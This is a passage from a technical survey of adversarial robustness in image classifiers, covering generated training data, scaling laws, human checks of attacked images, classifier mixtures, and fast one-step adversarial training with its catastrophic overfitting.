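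Even comparing robust and ordinary models of the same architecture leaves the accuracy loss uncertain by about a percentage point. For the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* uses the 96.0% accuracy reported in the paper that introduced the architecture, while RobustBench's own ordinarily trained model reaches 94.78%.

On ImageNet, robust classifiers trail the best ordinary model by about twice as much as they trail an ordinary model with matched architecture and training data, so roughly half of the larger gap reflects differences in architecture and data. That larger gap has narrowed. The average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%.

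### Extra photographs and generated images

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from training on more images. The first large step was robust self-training with extra unlabelled photographs, which Raghunathan's group also used. In 2019, Carmon and others used it to reach 59.53% robust accuracy, 6.5 points more than the published TRADES network, and their clean accuracy was higher too.

The extra photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), replaced them with pictures from generative models trained only on the original training set. Their best network had about the same robust accuracy as an earlier network of the same architecture trained with the extra photographs (66.10% versus 65.87%), but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

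Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) then used a better diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in a series of steps. The newer model needed only about 20 steps and produced more realistic pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, increased the number of pictures again. The table gives RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10.

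| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Self-training (Carmon) | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

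The networks also grew, so the images don't account for the whole improvement. Comparing networks of the same design is a fairer test of the images. Gowal's PreActResNet-18 reached 58.50% robust accuracy with 100 million generated images, while the best PreActResNet-18 in the comparison of Robust Alignment with ReBAT reached 51.65% without extra images. The gain from data is several times larger than the differences between the newer training losses.

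In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied the mixture of real and generated images. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and tested it with 40-step PGD.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
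| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The network trained without any real images did much better on both measures than the one trained only on real images. The first row probably exaggerates the difference, because the real-only network trained for 1,000 passes without early stopping and must have overfitted badly.

In their experiments with the transformer and 50 million generated images, raising the TRADES weight from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. In Zhang's original tests, by contrast, raising the weight lowered clean accuracy but increased robust accuracy. A weight that suited smaller training sets may be too high when there is enough data.

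### Whether generated images inflate the scores

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that the generated images make the benchmark too easy. They found that these images resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do, and that robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on only the most similar 1% or so of the generated images could give about as much robustness as training on all of them. They conclude that networks effectively train on near-duplicates of the test images, and that current benchmarks may overstate how robust the networks would be on new images.

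In Gowal's work, at least, the generators had access only to the training images, so they did not copy the test set. Some similarity to the test images is also unavoidable. The closest match to a given test image will usually be closer among 50 million pictures of the same kinds of object than among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The same would be true of 50 million new photographs, which few people would call an unfair advantage.

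Pan and colleagues attribute the similarity to generators sampling large numbers of images. If that is right, newly collected test images of the same kind should also have close matches among the generated images, and the robustness should carry over to them, though it might not carry over to pictures taken under different conditions. The 1% experiment doesn't settle this, because it used the test set to pick the most similar generated images, but it suggests that most of the generated images add little.

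An earlier experiment helps explain why closeness matters. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) divided six million generated images into ten equal groups by how easily a robust detector could tell them from real ones. Networks trained on the hardest group to detect had up to 4% higher robust accuracy than those trained on the easiest. The detector measured whether an image looked like CIFAR-10 in general, not whether it looked like a particular test image, so the gain doesn't seem to come from resemblance to the test images.

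### The current leaders

VanillaBench lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a later attack lowered the robust accuracy to 73.10%. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by replacing features close to their average with the average itself. Small changes to these features then have no effect, which masks the gradient. The later attack avoided this masking by using a smooth substitute for the replacement step when computing gradients.

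MeanSparse modified Bartoldson's network, which has 73.71%, so the modification appears to have made it slightly less robust. The other two MeanSparse entries in RobustBench's CIFAR tables also fell below the networks they modified. One fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, while the original network has 71.07%. The other, on CIFAR-100, fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench, while the original has 42.66%. As of April 2026, Bartoldson's network therefore led the CIFAR-10 table, and the network of Wang, Pang and colleagues led the CIFAR-100 table with 75.22% clean accuracy.

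Stronger results exist outside the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a larger vision transformer for 10,000 passes and reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary model in VanillaBench, a smaller gap than for any of the 98 robust models VanillaBench lists.

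The change on ImageNet is larger. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts to use generated images there brought limited gains. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that such images do improve robustness on ImageNet when the classifier also learns from the diffusion model's internal representations. The biggest improvement came from real photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The network learned to match each attacked image with its caption instead of a class label.

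To limit computation, they trained mostly on images shrunk to 84×84 pixels with a two-step attack, then briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. They estimate that using full-size images and the stronger attack throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Their largest network, with about a billion parameters, had 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. The best earlier network in their comparison had 78.9% and 59.6%.

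Smaller experiments separate some of the causes. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with the training images used in addition to ImageNet's own.

| Network | Additional images | Training length | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | Standard | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L | 13 million labelled | Standard | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million labelled | About three times as long | 77.2% | 58.3% |
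| ViT-L | 400 million captioned | About nine times as long | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H (larger) | 1.3 billion captioned | About 17 times as long | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together at every step. More varied images helped even without longer training, as the first two rows show. The larger network was worthwhile only with the extra data. It was just 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L when both trained on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points more robust with the 13 million additional images.

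Although the billion-parameter network was trained only against ℓ∞ changes, it also had 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier ℓ∞-trained model. Large-scale data has reduced the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models, but this network is still 7.1 points below the best ordinary ImageNet model.

### A scaling law for robustness

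If more data and larger networks keep helping, enough of both might solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much they could help on CIFAR-10 by fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data.

They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, using TRADES with a weight of 5 and a ten-step attack. The training sets held between 5 million and 100 million generated images, and each network saw each image once, with rare exceptions. They varied the realism of the images, mostly by changing the number of generator steps. They measured realism by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where zero is a perfect match. The seven sets of images had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

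One version of their law, slightly rewritten, is

L = A/N^α + B·(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β + E·(1 + FID)^ε

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to the results, including ε, which here isn't the perturbation budget. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power.

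The team fitted most of the constants to 40 training runs with the most realistic images, then fitted the two exponents for realism to runs with three other image sets. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets not used in the fitting. The remaining loss is 0.56 with images at an FID of 1.76, and would be 0.48 with perfectly realistic images.

The law can also help plan how to divide computation between N and D. A training run takes about 7,822·N·D operations, and loss is lowest for a given amount of computation when N and D grow at nearly the same rate. Four times the computation should therefore go toward roughly doubling both. By this rule, Wang and Pang's network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson's team used the same computation to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best network reached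 73.71% with more computation.

The law predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. The study's best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The prediction extends a fitted curve across nine orders of magnitude, so its details deserve little confidence. Two other versions of the law led to similar conclusions, but all three describe one family of networks on one dataset. Wu and Song's transformer already exceeds the best of those networks by 1.3 points, and a better architecture or algorithm could change both the speed of progress and the ceiling. It still seems safe to conclude that scaling these methods alone would take an impractical amount of compute.

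### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% could result from an error in the formula or from attacked images that are impossible to classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked images and then the clean originals, rating their confidence each time. GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified the attacked images.

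People's average accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people who classified it chose its original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid by this rule. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed nothing clear.

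If people would have classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The paper bases its estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels on this figure. The direct count of invalid images is lower, at 7.3% of the test set. The raters also misclassified some of the clean originals, which are only 32×32 pixels, so perhaps three or four of the 9.5 percentage points of error were not caused by the attack.

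The human figure is close to the scaling law's ceiling, and Bartoldson's team takes this as support for both. The agreement may be partly a coincidence. The human figure comes from only three raters, all from one research group. The attack also targeted the network, so the figure does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them.

The invalid images are harder to dismiss, and they affect two earlier arguments. Yang and colleagues showed that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, but an image within ε of a horse may no longer look like a horse. The invalid images also support the argument for SCORE that the true class probabilities can change within the budget, which seems to happen for a noticeable minority of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

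A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore the wrong target for this benchmark, because a network would have to label some pictures "horse" when people see a different animal. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Of the 2,629 images the network misclassified, 1,902 were still valid, so most of its errors remain.

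A fixed list of exclusions may not work for long, because attacks may make more images invalid as networks improve. Bartoldson's team cites earlier research in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. The team would prefer to redefine the attack to allow only changes that preserve the label, but nobody has an easy way to check that automatically.

In preliminary tests, the team found that the attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. When this happens, the network learns to give the original label to a picture of something else, which could be one cause of its lower clean accuracy.

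### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Instead of making one network both accurate and robust, a designer can combine two. The simplest mixture averages the class probabilities of an ordinary network g and a robust network h:

p(x) = (1 − α)·g(x) + α·h(x)

Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and the robust network's weight in the mixture, α, is 0.6. On a clean picture of a cat, the ordinary network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, while the robust one gives it only 0.40, which is a misclassification. The mixture gives "cat" 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64, so it classifies the picture correctly. On an attacked picture of a cat, the ordinary network gives "cat" 0.01 and the robust one gives it 0.95, so the mixture gives it 0.57 and is also correct. If the robust network had given "cat" only 0.80, the mixture would have given it 0.48 and misclassified the picture as "dog".

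Mixing a robust network with a standard one works best when the robust network is very confident in its correct answers, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong. *MixedNUTS* (2024) increases this difference in confidence by applying a nonlinear transformation to the robust network's scores before mixing. Choosing the transformation takes only a search over a few settings, and neither network needs further training. The transformation hardly changes the robust network's accuracy on its own, so the benefit comes from the change in its confidence.

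The table compares MixedNUTS with strong single networks and with Adaptive Smoothing, an earlier method in which a third network chooses the mixing weight for each image. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Single robust network | Adaptive Smoothing | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.23% / 68.06% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 85.21% / 38.72% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
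| ImageNet | 78.9% / 59.6% | – | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 7.9 points more clean accuracy than the single network and only 0.9 points less robust accuracy. Among the models in VanillaBench, the mixtures Adaptive Smoothing and MixedNUTS have the smallest gaps to the best ordinary classifier. Adaptive Smoothing is 4.3 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 10.9 on CIFAR-100, and MixedNUTS is 9.5 behind on ImageNet. An attack adapted to the design of MixedNUTS lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 70.08% to 69.71%.

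The extra accuracy requires running two networks for every prediction. In the CIFAR versions, the two together have about 500 million parameters. The ordinary networks had also been trained on large outside datasets that the robust CIFAR networks were not trained on, so some of the improvement comes from the extra data rather than from mixing.

Newer single networks have higher clean and robust accuracy than MixedNUTS on two of the three datasets: Wu and Song's transformer on CIFAR-10 and the billion-parameter network on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS still has 0.6 points more clean accuracy than the transformer, but 2.3 points less robust accuracy.

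## Fast adversarial training and the claim that one gradient step is enough

Larger networks and more training images have made classifiers more robust, but the attack multiplies the computation needed for every pass through the data. Two methods from 2019 and 2020 need only one or two gradient computations for each weight update. Free adversarial training builds its attack from a computation that the weight update already needs. Fast adversarial training, introduced by Wong and colleagues, takes a single attack step from a random starting point. They claimed it is as effective as PGD training. It matches earlier published PGD results, but in their own experiments PGD training does better when it uses the same modern training recipe.

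### Free adversarial training

To find how the loss depends on the weights, a program runs a batch of images forward through the network and then works backwards from the loss. The same backward pass can also give the gradient with respect to the pixels, with almost no extra computation. PGD training doesn't take advantage of this, because each attack step runs a full backward pass and keeps only the pixel gradient.

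Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both gradients every time. For each batch, their algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the current perturbation δ to the images and runs one forward and one backward pass.
2. It uses the weight gradient to take an ordinary training step.
3. It uses the pixel gradient to update the perturbation, δ ← clip(δ + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).
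4. It repeats these steps until it has used the batch m times, then moves to the next batch and keeps δ.

Both gradients come from the same point, so the network trains on a perturbation that is one weight update out of date. The first update on each new batch, or one update in eight when m = 8, uses a perturbation computed for different images.

To keep the number of updates the same as in ordinary training, Shafahi's team divided the number of passes through the data by m. Training on the same images several times in a row can hurt accuracy even on images that haven't been attacked. When the team tried this in ordinary training, small values of m had little effect, but large ones drastically lowered accuracy.

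The table gives their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD, seven steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

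With m = 8, free training took about as long as ordinary training and produced slightly more robust networks than PGD training, which took seven times as long. On CIFAR-100, free training reached 62.13% clean accuracy and 25.88% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 59.87% and 22.76% for PGD training. The PGD networks followed Mądry's long training schedule, and robust overfitting had probably weakened them.

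The order on CIFAR-10 changes under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured 41.47% robust accuracy for a network that Shafahi's team trained with the free method and 44.04% for Mądry's network. The free network is still far more robust than one trained without adversarial examples, and researchers continue to use the method. Awad and colleagues used it to train the robust networks in their transfer experiments, and *SORA* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

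### The guess about the starting point

Shafahi's algorithm starts each batch with the perturbation from the previous one, even though the images are unrelated. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, where the paper appeared, objected that the paper neither justified this choice nor tested the algorithm without it. In a reply that NeurIPS also published, Shafahi's team explained that with the old perturbation, the first gradient is computed at a partly random point near the clean image instead of at the clean image itself.

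Wong's group reached a similar idea by comparing free training with FGSM training. Both take steps of the full budget, but only free training produces networks that resist PGD. A perturbation left over from old images is unlikely to be a good attack on new ones, so Wong's group guessed that its content didn't matter and that the benefit came from starting anywhere other than the clean image. If so, one-step training should work from a random start, without reusing any batches.

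### One step from a random start

For each batch, fast adversarial training does the following:

1. It draws a starting change δ₀ for every pixel, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. It computes the pixel gradient at x + δ₀ and takes one step of size 1.25ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It clips the result to the budget, giving δ = clip(δ₀ + 1.25ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε).
4. It updates the weights on x + δ in the usual way.

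With a budget of eight colour levels, the step is ten levels. Suppose the gradient pushes a pixel upwards. A pixel that starts at −8 ends at +2, one that starts at −4 ends at +6, and one that starts anywhere above −2 ends at the limit of +8. The pixel therefore reaches the limit five times in eight, and otherwise ends between +2 and +8.

R+FGSM, the earlier one-step attack with a random start, allows fewer outcomes. Each of its two moves is exactly half the budget, so the pixel ends either at its original value or at the limit.

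Wong's group compared the two designs on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, training ten networks for each. Training on R+FGSM gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, because some runs worked fairly well and others failed. Switching to a uniform random start raised the average to 72.9%. Also doubling the step size, to the full budget, raised it to 86.2% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.75 points. Doubling the step size alone did not help.

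"Fast is better than free" varied the starting perturbation and the step size when training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and tested each network against a strong PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
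| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The two middle starting methods support the guess, since a random start did slightly better than the old perturbation. But the last row shows that a random start isn't enough. A step of 16 levels moves every pixel to the limit, whatever its starting value, and the network ends up with no robustness.

In both failed runs, the network was robust to PGD for a while and then suddenly stopped being so, a failure Wong's group named catastrophic overfitting. They kept some of the robustness by running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each pass through the data and stopping when accuracy under this attack collapsed. This gave 38.86% robust accuracy with the clean start and 40.38% with the 16-level step. Clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases because training had stopped early.

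### Whether the randomness matters

Wong's group suggested that the training examples need to cover the whole range of permitted changes. FGSM moves every pixel to the limit, so the network is never trained on smaller changes and may be robust only to the largest ones.

Free training is evidence against this explanation. Its perturbation starts at zero and moves in steps of exactly ε, so each pixel changes by −ε, 0 or ε, apart from any clipping to valid colour values. The network is trained on almost no intermediate values and still resists PGD.

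In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested the explanation by modifying ten-step PGD training so that the attack always finished by moving every pixel to the perturbation limit. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the usual version. Varied perturbations therefore aren't necessary if the attack finds good ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that the random start helps because it makes the final perturbation smaller. With the recommended settings, a pixel moves by about seven intensity levels on average instead of eight, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If this is right, FGSM with a slightly shorter step should work without a random start. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with early stopping and measured robust accuracy at the full budget of 8/255.

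| Starting point | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 36.35% |
| Clean image | 7/255 | 45.35% |
| Random | 10/255 | 45.60% |

The shorter step matched the random start to within the variation between runs. This result also fits the failure of the 16-level step, which makes the perturbation as large as plain FGSM's. The method Wong's group found works, but probably for a different reason from the one they gave.

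### An exact check on MNIST

One-step training had already produced networks that only seemed robust, so a good score under PGD might not convince anyone. Wong's group therefore used their exact solver on two small MNIST networks, the PGD-trained network and one of the same design trained with a single gradient step, both against perturbations of up to 0.3.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Exact, ε = 0.1 |
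|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 99.20% | 89.90% | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| One step, random start | 99.20% | 88.77% | 97.53% | 96.8% |

The exact figures rule out gradient masking as the explanation for the one-step network's robustness at 0.1, because the solver doesn't use gradients to find adversarial examples. They provide less evidence about robustness at the training budget, which is three times as large and was too hard for the solver.

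Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack, a stronger attack, to test the one-step MNIST network that Wong's group released. At the same budget of 0.3, they measured 82.93% accuracy, 5.8 points less than the original report. Mądry's MNIST network lost only 1.1 points and kept 88.50%. Mądry's network was larger, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Still, Wong's group called the two methods "nearly indistinguishable" on MNIST, which seems too generous at the full budget.

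On CIFAR-10, the one-step result held up better. AutoAttack lowered the released network's robust accuracy from 46.06% to 43.21%, about the same drop as for Mądry's network. This is good evidence that its robustness is real.

### Where the time went

The abstract reports a CIFAR-10 classifier that reaches 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training, compared with ten hours for "free" adversarial training. The introduction gives 80 hours for PGD training. Most of the time saved comes from changes unrelated to the attack.

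Wong's group borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary classifiers quickly. One is a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. It lets a network finish training in tens of passes through the data instead of hundreds. The other is mixed-precision arithmetic, which uses 16-bit numbers for many of the calculations because modern graphics processors handle them faster. The group also used a smaller network than Mądry or Shafahi.

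They then gave all three methods these advantages and looked for the shortest run that reached 45% robust accuracy. In the table, each reuse of the data in free training counts as a pass.

| Training | Passes | Seconds per pass | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, m = 8, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD, seven steps, new recipe | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |
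| Free, m = 8, new recipe | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| One step, new recipe | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

The time falls by a factor of nearly 800 from the first row to the last. Changing the recipe and network while keeping all seven attack steps accounts for a factor of about 280, and replacing the seven steps with one accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8.

One-step training needs two gradient computations per update, compared with eight for PGD, so each pass took a quarter of the time. But it needed 15 passes to reach 45%, while PGD needed ten, so the overall speedup was less than fourfold. Free training has the fastest passes, with one gradient computation per update, but it needed so many of them that it took as long as PGD.

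Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, found a similar ratio under an ℓ2 budget. They trained networks of the same design for 150 passes, without the new recipe. On CIFAR-10, training took 9.1 hours with seven steps, 2.9 hours with one and 1.2 hours without an attack. On Restricted ImageNet, the corresponding times were 127.5, 39.8 and 17.7 hours. The one-step networks were more accurate than the seven-step networks against small perturbations but less accurate against large ones.

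A threefold saving still matters to anyone who trains many networks, but it is about what one would expect from counting gradient computations, and far less than the hundredfold saving over free training that the abstract suggests.

### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Wong's group again changed the training recipe as well as the attack. They trained for 15 passes over the data on a machine with four graphics processors, starting with small images and moving to larger ones. The table compares their ResNet-50s with ResNet-50s produced by free training, which used m = 4 and the older recipe.

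| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | One step | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | One step | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

The two methods were about equally robust at 2/255, but the one-step network's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. At 4/255, its accuracy was five points lower on clean images and almost one point lower under attack. Calling the methods equivalent ignores this loss of clean accuracy.

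The two times were also measured at different numerical precisions. One-step training took 12.1 hours in mixed precision, while free training took 52.2 hours in 32-bit precision. In mixed precision, free training took 38.8 hours, so the one-step method is 3.2 times as fast, not 4.3 times.

Wong's group also tried free training with their new ImageNet recipe at 4/255. With the same computation as the one-step method, it reached at most 27.81% robust accuracy. They warn that they had not tuned the recipe for free training, and that more passes might have restored its performance.

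They did not train an ImageNet network with PGD, but Shafahi's team had already done so with two attack steps. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the team's two-step ResNet-50 had 64.1% accuracy on clean images and 36.4% under a 50-step PGD attack. Their ResNet-50 from free training had 60.2% and 31.9%. Shafahi's team described the two-step result as only slightly better, given that training took about 3.5 times as long. A free-trained ResNet-152 came within half a point of the two-step network's robustness and took about 2.4 times as long to train as the free ResNet-50.

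The two-step network was also about six points more robust and almost nine points more accurate on clean images than the one-step network that Wong's group trained later. It trained for much longer, so the extra attack step may not be the main cause. Even so, the best available comparison on ImageNet does not support the claim that one step is as good as several.

The random start also seems to have been unnecessary on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same recipe and got 42.1% robust accuracy at 2/255 with plain FGSM, compared with 41.1% with a random start. At 4/255 the figures were 30.6% and 27.8%. They ran each version only once, so the small differences may be chance, but plain FGSM did not collapse at either perturbation size.

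### PGD training with the same recipe

On CIFAR-10, whether one step is as effective as PGD depends on which PGD network it is compared with. Wong's group compared the one-step network's robust accuracy of 46.06% with the 45.80% that Mądry's group had reported for a larger network under a weaker attack. The same table also gives results for all three methods trained with the new recipe, for longer than the minimum needed to reach 45%.

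| Training, new recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| One step, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |

PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than one-step training, but its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower. The new recipe had improved the robustness of PGD training by almost five points over Mądry's published figure, despite the smaller network. A likely reason is that the short schedule ends before robust overfitting sets in. One-step training had matched Mądry's figure, but not what PGD training could achieve with the same recipe.

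The 45% target in the timing comparison hides this difference because it is close to the best that the one-step method achieved, while PGD training exceeded it in ten passes and kept improving. The target was a natural choice, because earlier methods had stopped at about that level.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the comparison with the same type of network and almost the same recipe. They averaged five runs of each method.

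| Training | Gradient computations per update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 2 | 84.32% | 45.10% |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 77.92% | 45.90% |
| PGD, two steps | 3 | 82.15% | 48.43% |
| PGD, ten steps | 11 | 81.88% | 50.04% |

The second attack step added 3.3 points of robust accuracy, and the next eight added only 1.6. Wong's group were therefore right that training can succeed with a rough approximation to the worst case, and that long attacks have diminishing returns. But training with one step still gives about five points less robust accuracy than training with ten. On a limited budget, two steps look like a better choice than one, since they recover two thirds of that loss for about 50% more computation.

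The gap is similar under AutoAttack, a stronger test. The one-step network that Wong's group released has 43.21% robust accuracy, while the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* has 48.51%, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Those two networks were trained with different recipes, but *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retested both methods under one protocol, using weight averaging for PGD training, and also found the original one-step method well behind. The one-step method's results also varied widely from run to run.

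## Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

One-step training can work for many passes through the data and then fail within a single pass. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tracked only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had improved.

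Wong's group named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it destroys robustness on the training images too. Researchers largely agree on what happens to the attack during the collapse, but they disagree about what causes the collapse.

### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst permitted change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

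E[ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random change drawn uniformly from within the budget, and cos is the cosine similarity, so the value is 1 if the gradient always points the same way. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above that under FGSM, so the one-step attack was nearly as good as the multi-step one.

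Untrained networks already have high alignment. It was 0.85 for the ResNet-18, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it is at least 0.5 for very wide networks with one convolutional layer and random weights. One-step training therefore starts with an attack that works, and the attack stops working because of something the network learns later.

To find out what, they trained a network with only four 3×3 filters at a budget of 10/255. It collapsed around the sixth pass. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and only its weights grew. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

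The filter feeds one ReLU unit for each position in the image, and a unit contributes to the gradient only when it is on. Most of the Laplace filter's units were off for a clean image, but a little noise switched on nearly half of them. Suppose there are 100 units with equal weights, and 4 are on for the clean image and 50 for the noisy one, including 2 that are on for both. The cosine between the two gradients is then 2/√(4 × 50), or 0.14, so the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts the gradient a short distance away. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible in the ResNet-18, so deep networks may lose their linearity in a more complex way.

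### Why a random start only delays the collapse

On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training works up to a budget of 6/255. Adding a random start, with the step size Wong's group recommended, extends this to 9/255. At 10/255 the network again ends with no robustness, and on SVHN training with the random start fails at 8/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation, that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, also predicts a limit. For a step of size α, they calculate that the root mean square change to a pixel is

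√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With the recommended α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε. So the random start shrinks the perturbation by a fixed proportion, and a large enough ε cancels the benefit. At ε = 10/255, the typical change is 8.9 colour levels, more than the eight levels at which plain FGSM had already failed.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. The same formula gives a typical change of 8.0 levels at a budget of 9/255. Training with a random start did not collapse at that budget, while plain FGSM collapsed with changes of the same size.

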